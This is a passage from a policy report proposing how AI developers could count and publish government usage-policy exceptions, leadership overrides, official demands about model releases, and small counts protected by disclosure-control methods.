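The designation relied on two laws, and two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation under one law was unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

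A count of exceptions would have given a poor picture of this dispute because it would have left out the most important event, a refusal. If the Pentagon then stopped using Claude, the count would fall, as if Anthropic had tightened its rules. A developer could also report how many requests for exceptions it had refused, but because the two courts disagree, it couldn't be sure of legal protection if an agency punished it for publishing that number.

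### The restrictions in OpenAI's agreement

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company's February agreement with the Pentagon prohibits three uses of OpenAI's technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions.

The first two sound like Anthropic's two bans, but they may be narrower. Under one clause that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made public, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*) that "intentionally" lets the department do much as it likes and call the result an accident. Agencies that collect foreigners' messages also collect many from Americans, and call this incidental.

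The word "direct" raises a similar doubt. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker expected OpenAI to accept its models being part of an autonomous weapons system and to look for an acceptable use within it. Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, but the post draws only on public reporting.

Shoker also says that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" language, so the contract apparently combines a very broad permission with three limits. xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms, according to Fortune (2026), and so did Google. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) points out that lawfulness is only a minimum and doesn't settle whether civil liberties protections or technical safety standards are adequate.

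### How the loosest rules can produce the lowest count

Suppose three developers start with the same usage policy, which has five bans that matter to government customers: intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations, weapons, surveillance, and automated decisions about individuals. Each developer supplies the same four agencies and reports how many of its contracts contain an exception.

| | What the developer does | What the agencies may do | Exceptions reported |
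|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Signs a separate exception with each agency | Intelligence analysis only | 4 |
| Developer B | Signs one contract for "any lawful use" by all four | Anything lawful | 1 |
| Developer C | Deletes all five bans from its general policy | Anything lawful | 0 |

All three reports are true, but a reader who used them to rank the developers by strictness would get the order wrong. Developer A looks the most permissive even though it has kept four of its five bans, and Developer C, which has kept none, looks the strictest.

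OpenAI has already made a change like developer C's, on a smaller scale. When Shoker joined in 2021, the company prohibited all military use, and in 2024 it replaced the prohibition with vaguer language. A military contract that needed an exception in 2023 might not have needed one in 2025.

### Decisions that become precedent

A developer can also change what its rules allow by interpreting them. In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its national security work, in which it said it would not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement and accountability, or uses that evade legal obligations or oversight. The company will apply the principles to each new opportunity through a set process, and expects the documented decisions to build up a body of "case law".

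The principles leave many questions to that case law. They don't rule out offensive military operations or all targeting. Their standard of appropriate human judgement doesn't require a human decision on every action a system takes, provided that people make informed decisions about its operating conditions, including target types and limits on time and area. If OpenAI approved a targeting tool on this basis, it would be applying its rule, so a count of exceptions would stay at zero. Approval of the next similar tool could follow that precedent.

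OpenAI says it will share the precedents within the company, as far as its legal and security obligations allow, but it does not promise to share them with the public. The comparison with case law fails here, because courts normally publish the decisions that others must follow.

OpenAI could publish a count of these decisions without describing any customer. Every six months, it might report that it reviewed 30 opportunities, approved 22, approved 5 with conditions and refused 3, and that 4 of the decisions settled a new question. The last figure would be the most useful because it would show how often the meaning of the principles had changed while their text stayed the same. The process already depends on documented decisions, so the extra work should be small.

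### A proposal to count overrides

The most detailed plan for counting such decisions comes from Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who tried to persuade Google to limit its military work. Turner posted *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The framework proposes two standards for sales to military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. A human must exercise appropriate control over each use of force, and agencies must not use the company's AI for bulk profiling of people who aren't already under investigation.

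A review body of seven people, mostly AI researchers, would check contracts against the standards. It could not block a contract. If it found one non-compliant, the chief scientist or the chief executive could still go ahead, but would have to explain the decision to the body in writing within 30 days. Each year the body would report to all staff who work on the AI systems concerned. The report would give:

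- the number of contracts reviewed, by classification level and type of agency
- the number found compliant, non-compliant or in need of modification
- the number of problems corrected, pending or unresolved
- the number of reviews in which classification limited discussion by the full body
- the number of times the body's access was restricted
- the number of overrides, where leaders went ahead despite a finding of non-compliance

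Google didn't adopt the plan. Turner, writing as turntrout, says in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told him to send it to two senior policy staff, who had not dealt with it by the time Google signed its Pentagon deal. He adds in Transformer that fairly junior employees initially reviewed it and the senior staff never replied. The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) listed his resignation in July.

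The counts are well chosen. The number of overrides shows whether leaders follow the company's own rules, which the number of exceptions can't show. The two figures on restricted reviews show how much to trust the other counts. If the body had found no violations in 40 reviews but classification had limited 35 of them, the lack of findings would be very weak evidence of compliance.

The framework needs a clearer definition of an override. Its executive summary counts an override only if the review body maintains its objection after leaders decline to act. The detailed rules count every case in which leaders go ahead, and record separately whether the body still objects. Suppose the body finds four violations, leaders correct one and go ahead with three, and the body then drops one objection. The summary's definition gives two overrides and the detailed rules give three. The detailed rules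 are better because they prevent leaders from lowering the count by persuading the body to drop its objections afterwards.

The report should print both the number of contracts reviewed and the number of findings, because it would count findings separately for each agency or end user. If 10 contracts serve 25 agencies, three overrides are 12 per cent of the 25 findings, but a reader who divided them by the number of contracts would get 30 per cent.

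Counts of overrides, like counts of exceptions, will be low if a developer's standards are so weak that it rarely breaks them. The framework reduces this risk by requiring the company to give staff 30 days' notice before it changes the review body's mandate. To dissolve the body, the company would also have to disclose any unresolved findings. A developer could make a similar promise in its public report to announce in advance any figure it plans to drop.

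### Whether the government can classify a company's findings

The government might object to these counts because some would come from reviews of classified contracts. According to the framework, the findings are "The Company's own work product", and the government has no authority to classify the existence of a concern, the direction of a finding or the unclassified reasoning behind it, because these are employees' professional judgements.

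This argument is only partly convincing. The judgement that a product falls short of a company's own standard belongs to the company. But a company's own document can still contain a government secret, for example if an employee copies a classified fact into a memo. Twitter itself counted the demands it had received, and the government still classified the total and won in court.

Even a finding published without details can reveal a secret, though a total is less likely to. Suppose a developer is known to supply a single system to one military command, and its review body reports one violation of the human-control standard. Readers would learn that the command uses AI to select targets without enough human control. They would learn much less if the violation were counted in a total of 25 findings about different agencies.

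The framework's own safeguards suggest that its claim might fail. Reviewers with security clearances must take training and are personally responsible for keeping classified details out of their summaries. If the government objects to a summary, the company will pay for an outside lawyer, and the reviewer's duty to report is suspended if that lawyer confirms a credible legal risk. These precautions are sensible, but they would be unnecessary if the government could never be right to object. They also make an individual employee, who has probably signed a secrecy agreement, the first to face legal danger.

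Contracts whose existence is secret create a more direct conflict. The framework bars anyone from using classification to hide a contract's existence, agency or purpose from the review body, but only two or three of the seven members would have clearances. A company can't promise to tell the members without clearances about a secret contract unless the government agrees.

A better solution is for the developer to insist on a contract term stating that yearly totals of findings and overrides are unclassified. The framework already takes this approach to monitoring, since the company would turn down any contract where classification prevented it from monitoring and suspending high-risk uses. The term should also cover publication, because the developer should assume that anything it sends to thousands of employees will leak.

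The framework also treats the review body's findings as confidential legal communications, to protect them from people who sue the company. The annual report therefore includes only the counts, not the written findings. A developer that wants to publish the counts should first ask its lawyers whether doing so would weaken the protection.

### A definition of a reportable exception

A reportable exception is a permission for a government agency to use a model in a way that the developer's baseline policy forbids for ordinary business customers. The baseline is the usage policy in force at the time of the developer's first report. The developer should count each combination of agency and ban once if a permission is in force on the last day of the half-year.

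A tailored contract counts as an exception even if the usage policy has a standing clause that allows tailoring, as Anthropic's does, because an ordinary business customer couldn't get the same terms. "Permission" covers contracts, amendments, emails and terms agreed through a reseller.

A contract for "any lawful use" counts as an exception to every ban on something the agency could lawfully do. In the example, developer A would still report 4 exceptions, one for each agency. Developers B and C would each report 20, because each of the four agencies is exempt from five bans. If B's contract had kept two of the bans in full, B would report 12.

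A contract that weakens a ban without removing it should count as making an exception. For example, if the baseline forbids all surveillance and the contract forbids only "intentional" domestic surveillance, the agency has gained a permission. The developer should mark such exceptions as partial so that readers can distinguish them from cases where the ban was removed completely.

The counts depend on how the developer divides its policy into bans, because splitting one ban into three would triple some of them. The developer should use the policy's own headings, publish the list of bans and keep it fixed.

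Exceptions are harder to count when the policy is vague. OpenAI told Bloomberg that the use of its models in a drone swarm trial would have to comply with its usage policy. But Shoker noted that people could read the policy in different ways, depending on whether they think a voice-command tool helps to build a weapon. The developer should count doubtful cases like this one and state how many of them the total includes. Otherwise it could reduce its total by writing a vaguer policy.

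### Four hard cases

A custom model with fewer refusals isn't necessarily an exception. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Answering legitimate questions about disease doesn't break the rules, so a model that does this needs no exception. But if a developer agrees to train a model to do something the baseline forbids, that agreement should count as an exception. The transparency report should also have a separate line for agencies whose models the developer has trained to refuse less. Readers would then depend less on leaked or redacted documents for facts like those in dispute over OpenAI's "minimal refusal rates".

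Switching off a safeguard changes how a developer enforces its rules, but not the rules themselves. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The government version, Claude Gov, only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and it can't block anything. Turner wrote on X that Google had gone further and promised to modify its safety filters at the government's request, Fortune reported. These arrangements belong on a separate line for agencies with reduced safeguards. The test should again be whether an ordinary business customer could get the same setting. Anthropic lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards for cybersecurity work, so an agency accepted on the same criteria as other customers would not count.

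A count taken on the last day of the half-year misses any project waiver that has already expired. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, stated in the lawsuit that its leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. (Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.) If a developer granted three one-week waivers by phone in March, its count on 30 June would be zero, so it should also report the three exceptions granted during the half-year. It should record each spoken waiver on the day it is granted. Six monthly renewals for the same project would count as one exception. A waiver that leaders granted against a reviewer's finding would also count as an override, so the report should say how many cases appear in both figures.

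When a developer changes its general policy, it needs to count exceptions against both the old and new versions. If developer C deleted its five bans in 2027, it should report 20 exceptions to the old policy and none to the new one, and print the deleted text. After four half-yearly reports, it could use the new policy alone, since readers would have had two years to notice the change. Reporting both counts is also useful when a developer tightens its rules. If it adds a ban but lets four agencies continue as before, the count under the new policy is four higher, although no agency has gained a permission.

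The baseline leaves out changes made before the first report. If OpenAI began reporting now, its reports would never show the prohibition on military use that it removed in 2024. A developer's first report should therefore list every earlier change to its rules on military, intelligence and police use, with the date and the old wording.

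## Counting government demands about models

In 2026 the US government began telling AI developers when they could release a model, who could use it and what they had to fix first. These demands concern models, not users' data, so a developer that wants to count them can't use section 1874's bands and has to design its own report.

### Testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for national security risks. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under an earlier name, and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and some testing can take place in classified settings, according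 to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Participation is voluntary, and CAISI still lacks permanent legal standing, as SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) points out. The public learned of the agreements from the government. The announcement doesn't mention any duty of secrecy for developers, although classified testing would normally impose one.

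NIST also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The government has already published the kind of total a developer might publish, but without a breakdown by company. Suppose the five developers reported 17, 14, 6, 3 and 2 evaluations. Readers could check the sum, 42, against the official figure and see that two companies accounted for about three-quarters of the evaluations. Each developer should also give the number of models tested, because 17 evaluations could cover 17 models or include repeated tests of only three.

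### The early-access framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to models. A developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified testing process. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help the government choose those partners. The public may wait much longer than 30 days, since the partners get the model first.

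The order cites no statute that would allow mandatory review, as Just Security observed, and it disclaims any compulsory licensing. It says the government's access will be subject to "nondisclosure requirements". In context, the phrase seems meant to protect developers' secrets while officials hold a model. Agencies could also use it to stop developers from talking, and outsiders can't check because the framework is secret.

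The White House announced that it had finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

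The two sides then agreed on what the government would produce, but it still declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of withheld records, which covers 30 documents totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page text of the framework dated 31 July, for which the government claimed the exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute and privileged internal documents. Protect Democracy had also asked for records naming the trusted partners and the framework's legal authority.

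*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists unanswered questions about the framework, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Counts can show how agencies use the framework's rules, though not what the rules are. A developer might report that it submitted four models and that the government held them for 70 days in total. The number of models designated as covered would be harder to publish because the designation process is classified. The number submitted is safer to publish because submitting a model is the developer's own act, but the developer should first check the terms it accepted.

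### The export-control directive of 12 June

At 5.21 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the department's letter threatened criminal charges.

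The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the letter relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That is an odd basis for an order covering every foreign national. The department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued, and the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked in a congressional letter whether the department had followed the required notice process.

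Doubts about the order's legality shouldn't keep it out of the count. Anthropic received a written order backed by penalties and obeyed it. A report that left out every order of doubtful legality would omit the ones readers most need to know about.

The government doesn't publish letters of this kind, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. But no gag seems to have applied to Anthropic, which announced the order the same day in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter itself on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

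On 26 June a second letter allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5. The department dropped the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 began to return the next day.

A count would have recorded what happened before and after the order, which was already public knowledge because customers around the world had lost the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the government first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out that account alongside Anthropic's view that the weakness was minor. If Anthropic had quietly agreed, the public might never have heard of the request. According to Axios'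 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the second letter also recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no details. A line in the report for safeguards changed at the government's request would at least have shown whether there were any.

A count would matter far more for an order about an unreleased model than for one about a released model. No customer would notice that the unreleased model was missing, so the developer's report might be the only sign that the order existed.

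### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Later in June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. The request became public on 25 June through an unnamed source and a report on Sam Altman's memo to staff, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the request when it launched the model the next day. Neither account mentions a legal power behind the request, and OpenAI was evidently free to discuss it.

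About 20 companies received GPT-5.6 at first. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them, while OpenAI's announcement says only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. The difference matters because a power of approval is a veto over OpenAI's customers. A count of proposed and rejected companies could settle whether the government had that power. For example, if OpenAI reported that it had proposed 25 companies and officials had rejected five, readers would know that it did.

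The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The article, also by Conner, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government now influences which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

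The best evidence for this view comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. In July a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. S&P Global (2026) reported his answer that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order's voluntary path. The evidence against this view is that the order expressly rules out licensing and that OpenAI described its limited launch as a short-term step.

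Developers' counts could help settle the argument if they showed how many requests each developer refused and how many refusals led to a binding order. If developers had refused five of 12 requests without consequence, it would be credible to call the requests "voluntary". Anthropic's refusal, the only one described in these cases, did lead to an order. If developers agreed to every request, readers couldn't tell from the counts whether the requests were reasonable or the developers were afraid to refuse.

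### Five types of demand

A report could sort demands into five types.

| Type | Test | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding order | Relies on a legal power and carries a penalty for refusal | The directive of 12 June |
| Formal request | Comes in a signed letter or under a written agreement, and the developer may refuse | A proposed CAISI evaluation under a signed agreement |
| Informal request | Comes in any other way, such as a call, meeting or email | The request to limit GPT-5.6, unless a signed letter made it |
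| Request for testing access | Asks to examine a model | The emails pressing Meta to accept security reviews |
| Request to change safeguards | Would change what customers' models will or won't do | The request to fix Fable 5 |

The types overlap because "binding", "formal" and "informal" describe a demand's force, while "testing access" and "safeguards" describe its subject. The emails to Meta, for example, were both an informal request and a request for testing access. A developer should therefore classify each demand by both force and subject. It should also add "release or access" as a subject, since the directive and the GPT-5.6 request fit neither existing subject.

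Suppose a developer receives 12 demands in a half-year:

| By force | | By subject | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding orders | 1 | Release or access | 2 |
| Formal requests | 6 | Testing access | 7 |
| Informal requests | 5 | Safeguards | 3 |
| **Total** | **12** | **Total** | **12** |

If the developer used the five types as a single list, the counts would add up to 22 and still leave out the subject of two demands.

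Some demands could fit under two subjects. For example, the government would apparently have accepted either a repair to Fable 5 or its withdrawal. A sensible rule is to classify such a demand by the least drastic action that would have satisfied officials, so this one would count under safeguards. A CAISI request for a version of a model without safeguards belongs under testing access, because the model customers use stays the same.

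The safeguards line should separate requests to strengthen protections from requests to weaken them. A reader who saw only a total of 3 couldn't tell whether officials had tried to make a model safer or more obedient. Developers should count contract terms such as the Pentagon's "any lawful use" only as exceptions, not on this line.

The report also needs a rule for what counts as one demand. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic two letters in June, but the second only relaxed the first, so they should count as one order. A later letter that widened the restrictions would count as another. The developer should also give the number of models affected, which was two in this case, and the length of each restriction. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days from its limited launch to the government's clearance. These figures show more about the effect of the demands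 than the number of demands does, just as the number of accounts shows more than the number of orders in the surveillance reports.

### Why informal pressure is the hardest to count

A report that counted only binding orders would have badly misled readers about June 2026. Anthropic would have reported one order and OpenAI and Meta none, although the government was pressing all three. A company that cooperates before it receives an order would appear to be under the least government pressure.

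Informal requests are hard to count because they often have no clear beginning. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch. Altman also spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Participants could honestly disagree about whether that was a question about progress or a demand to wait, and a developer that wants good relations with the government has a reason to choose the milder description.

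The number is also easy to manipulate. According to The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report, officials pressed Meta through emails, and Meta expected to sign an agreement soon. If officials sent ten emails, Meta could report ten requests to suggest harassment, one request to be accurate, or none by arguing that it was already negotiating.

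The most effective pressure may not involve a request, so any rule based on requests would miss it. After Kessler's testimony, for example, a developer might delay a model because it expects a directive, even though no one has asked for a delay.

### When an informal request becomes reportable

A developer should report an informal request when an official, or someone speaking for one, asks it to take, delay or stop a specific action concerning an identifiable model or testing agreement. The request counts whether the developer agrees or refuses. Several requests for the same action on the same model count once per half-year, even if they come from different offices. A request for a substantially broader action counts separately.

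Under this rule, the two White House offices made one request about GPT-5.6, and Lutnick's conversation with Altman does not count as another if he was seeking the same delay. Axios reported that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need approval for each customer. If officials first asked for a staggered launch and later for approval of every customer, OpenAI should report two requests. Meta's emails count as one request, and so does the request to fix or withdraw Fable 5, even though Anthropic refused it.

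The rule leaves out general speeches, factual questions and warnings that let the developer decide what to do. If an official reports a way around a model's safeguards, the developer should count the warning only if the official also says the model must stay offline until the developer fixes the problem. Without this distinction, the count would rise whenever the government gave useful security advice, and both sides would have a reason to share less.

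Staff should log each request within two working days, recording the official's words as closely as they can remember them. A lawyer who wasn't in the conversation should then classify the request. Classification will still require judgement, but this process stops the person who negotiated with the official from deciding months later that no request took place.

A separate line can capture some of the silent pressure. The developer would report how many times it changed a model's release date, customers or safeguards after discussing that model with the government without receiving a reportable request. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, so the developer shouldn't add them to the total. But if this count rose from one to six while requests fell from six to one, readers would have good reason to suspect that officials had started hinting at what they wanted instead of requesting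 it.

### Whether FISA could compel a developer's help

FISA mainly concerns users' communications, but it can also force a company to do technical work. A traditional surveillance order can require a "specified person" to provide the technical assistance needed to carry it out. A section 702 directive can require a provider to give the government all the "information, facilities, or assistance" necessary to collect a foreign target's communications.

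In the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024, Congress widened the range of companies that can receive these directives. The surveillance court and its appeals court had ruled that one company, reportedly a data centre operator, fell outside the old definition of a provider. Congress responded by adding any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It made exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case, but the statute contains no such limit.

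The change probably made little difference to OpenAI's and Anthropic's public chatbots, because the old definition already included companies that store or process data for the public over a network. The change matters more for a developer that only maintains models on its business customers' servers, because access to that equipment might be enough to meet the new definition. The new wording lapsed with section 702, so its future depends on renewal. Traditional orders remain available and don't depend on the definition.

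The government could probably use FISA to make a developer build a tool that copies a target's conversations with a chatbot as they happen. It could not plausibly use FISA to delay a model's release or get early access for testing, since neither would collect anyone's communications. A harder case would be an order to alter a model so that it draws information out of a target. No court has publicly ruled on whether that counts as assistance with surveillance, and the developer could ask the surveillance court to set the order aside.

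Any such order would fall within the existing bands, but the bands would hide the part that concerns the model. Suppose a developer receives one directive covering 200 accounts and must spend three months building a collection tool. In format 3, it would report 0-249 demands and 0-249 selectors. A developer that handed over one user's old messages would report the same. If officials later asked for changes to the tool under the same directive, even an exact count of demands might not increase.

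The developer can't move this work into its count of model demands, because the FISA gag still applies and counting it there could reveal the order. As with secret contracts, every report should note that it excludes anything a FISA order or directive requires.

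## Setting bands, delays and categories when the numbers are small

A company can receive thousands of surveillance demands, so a report that gives the number in wide bands can still be informative. An AI developer may have fewer than 20 classified contracts, usage-policy exceptions or overrides, so even the narrowest statutory band, 0-99, would cover every plausible number. Narrower bands are more informative, but readers can combine them with public facts to work out numbers the developer meant to keep secret.

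### Measuring what a band conveys

Information theory measures how much someone learns from an answer by how unexpected it was. If a reader thought an answer had probability *p*, learning it conveys log2(1/*p*) bits. The result of a fair coin toss, for example, conveys log2(2), or one bit. A reader who is already certain that a count lies between 0 and 99 gives that band a probability of 1, so publishing it conveys log2(1), or zero bits.

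Suppose the developer uses five bands instead: 0, 1-4, 5-9, 10-19, and 20 or more. If the reader thinks all five equally likely, the report conveys log2(5), or about 2.3 bits. An exact count would convey about 4.3 bits if the reader thought every number from 0 to 19 equally likely.

Readers usually have some idea of which band to expect. Say a reader gives the five bands probabilities of 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 per cent. The average information, weighted by these probabilities, falls to about 1.7 bits. A report of 0 would convey only 0.7 bits because the reader expected it, while "20 or more" would convey 4.3. Later reports also tend to convey less than the first. If the reader thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the band will stay the same, and that the other four are equally likely, the next report conveys about 0.7 bits on average.

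A designer can use this to place the boundaries. If nearly every developer has between one and four exceptions, the 1-4 band should be split. But the number of bits doesn't measure how useful the information is. The bands 0-4, 5-9, 10-14, 15-19, and 20 or more could also convey 2.3 bits, yet a reader who saw 0-4 wouldn't know whether the developer had made any exceptions, which is what most citizens would want to know first.

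Bits are also a poor guide to how well a secret is protected. A spy who has narrowed the number of classified contracts to 4 or 5 lacks one bit, as does a spy who has narrowed it to 1 or 15, but the first spy knows the number to within one. *Quantifying Privacy* (2014) proposes a measure of disclosure risk that uses the candidate values as well as their probabilities, so it can detect when a spy is close to the true number. For a report with five or six numbers, the developer can simply list the values of each that a well-informed reader couldn't rule out.

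### How readers can work out the hidden number

Suppose a developer reports 10-14 government contracts, and nine are already public. Then between one and five are not public. Widening the band to 10-19 would still reveal that at least one contract is not public, but a band of 5-14 would not. If the developer instead reported 5-9, the total would have to be exactly nine, so readers would know that every contract is already public.

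The unannounced contracts may just be small orders. The subtraction endangers a secret only if the total includes contracts whose existence is classified.

Changes from one report to the next can reveal more than either report alone. Suppose the developer reports 5-9 contracts one year and 10-14 the next, and the press reports a rumoured new contract in between. If readers believe that nothing else changed, they can conclude that the rumour was true and that the count went from nine to ten. They can then add each later announcement to ten and follow the exact count for years, even though the developer publishes only bands. If the developer might have signed two contracts that year, readers are less certain, because the count could have gone from eight to ten or from nine to eleven.

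Reports for overlapping periods cause a similar problem. Suppose that every quarter a developer publishes the number of requests to delay a release over the previous 12 months. It reports two for the calendar year 2027 and three for the year to March 2028. The first quarter of 2028 must have had one more request than the first quarter of 2027. Readers who know there were none in the first quarter of 2027 can infer that there was one in the first quarter of 2028 and look for a model that came out late. Bands don't always prevent this. If the developer reported 1-4 for the calendar year 2027 and 0 for the year to June 2028, every request must have come in the first half of 2027.

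Overlapping categories can be just as revealing. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer et al., 2025) gives an example with two tables of working hours. One shows six men working under 20 hours a week and the other shows seven working under 25, so anyone who compares them learns that exactly one man works between 20 and 24 hours. A developer would make the same mistake if it told investors that six of its contracts were worth less than $20 million and Congress that seven were worth less than $25 million.

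The simplest precaution is to choose one set of bands and one set of non-overlapping periods and use them everywhere, including in interviews and company filings.

### Suppression and rounding

Official statisticians have worked on these problems for decades, mainly to protect people and businesses, though some also protect military information. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *disclosure control and rounding policy*, statisticians consult the ministry's experts on whether a figure may threaten security. They can group categories, combine several years, round the figure, hide it or withhold the data entirely. The ministry sets no fixed threshold and decides case by case. That suits a body that publishes hundreds of different tables, but a developer that could choose a new method each year could pick the most flattering one.

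Many agencies treat any count below 3 or 5 as too small to publish, according to *iLBA* (2026), which describes software for protecting tables of counts. The next table applies several common methods to a developer with 13 unclassified contracts and 4 classified ones. The last column assumes readers know which method the developer used.

| Method | Unclassified (13) | Classified (4) | Total (17) | Possible values for the classified figure |
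|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide counts of 1 to 4 | 13 | Hidden | 17 | 4 |
| Hide a second figure too | Hidden | Hidden | 17 | 1 to 4, or 13 to 16 |
| Leave the hidden figure out of the total | 13 | Hidden | 13 | 1 to 4 |
| Round each figure to the nearest 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 3 or 4 |
| Round up or down so that the figures add up | 15 | 5 | 20 | 1 to 9 |
| Hide counts below 10 and round the rest to the nearest 5 | 15 | Hidden | 15 | 0 to 4 |

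If the developer hides only the small figure, a reader can work it out by subtracting 13 from 17. The FCDO, the UK's foreign ministry, therefore hides at least one more value when it needs to. In a table with only two categories, that leaves only the total. The UK's Department for Education (DfE) instead requires researchers who use its data to recalculate the total from the remaining figures, which would turn 17 into 13. This keeps the 13 exact and still hides the 4, but the developer has to label the new total clearly, or journalists will quote it as the full number of contracts.

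Ordinary rounding protects small counts less than it appears to. If a report rounds to the nearest 5 and gives an unclassified figure of 15, a classified figure of 5 and a total of 15, the true total must be between 13 and 17, the unclassified figure at least 13 and the classified figure at least 3. Only three combinations fit: 13 and 3, 13 and 4, or 14 and 3. Hundepool and colleagues advise against using ordinary rounding to protect counts because readers can undo it so easily.

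They prefer controlled rounding, in which a computer chooses whether to round each figure up or down so that the published table adds up. It gives more protection, but a reader who sees 5 knows only that the true number is between 1 and 9, which for a count of 4 is barely more informative than a band.

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has compared the method in the last row, known as the 10-5 rule, with adding small random changes to the figures. It generally recommends random changes, because nobody can tell which small counts are real and subtracting published figures gives inconsistent answers. This works well for a census, where a few small errors among thousands of figures hardly matter, but it would be a bad choice for a developer. Suppose the developer adds one to a figure 10 per cent of the time and subtracts one 10 per cent of the time. If its leaders had overruled a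 reviewer once that year, there would be a one-in-ten chance that it reported no overrides. Readers couldn't trust the most important zero in the report, and the developer could blame any real mistake on the random changes.

### When zero should have its own band

Statisticians often hide small counts but publish zeros. The British government's *Rounding policy* for statistics on qualifications shows counts of 1 to 4 as "fewer than 5" and a true zero as 0. The surveillance bands instead combine zero with the small counts.

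Whether zero should have its own band depends on whether the existence of a single case is secret. For overrides, it should, because the difference between none and one matters more than the difference between one and four. An override is a company's own decision, and disclosing that there was at least one doesn't reveal whose contract it concerned. But if the existence of a single contract is classified, even a band of 1-4 reveals that there is one.

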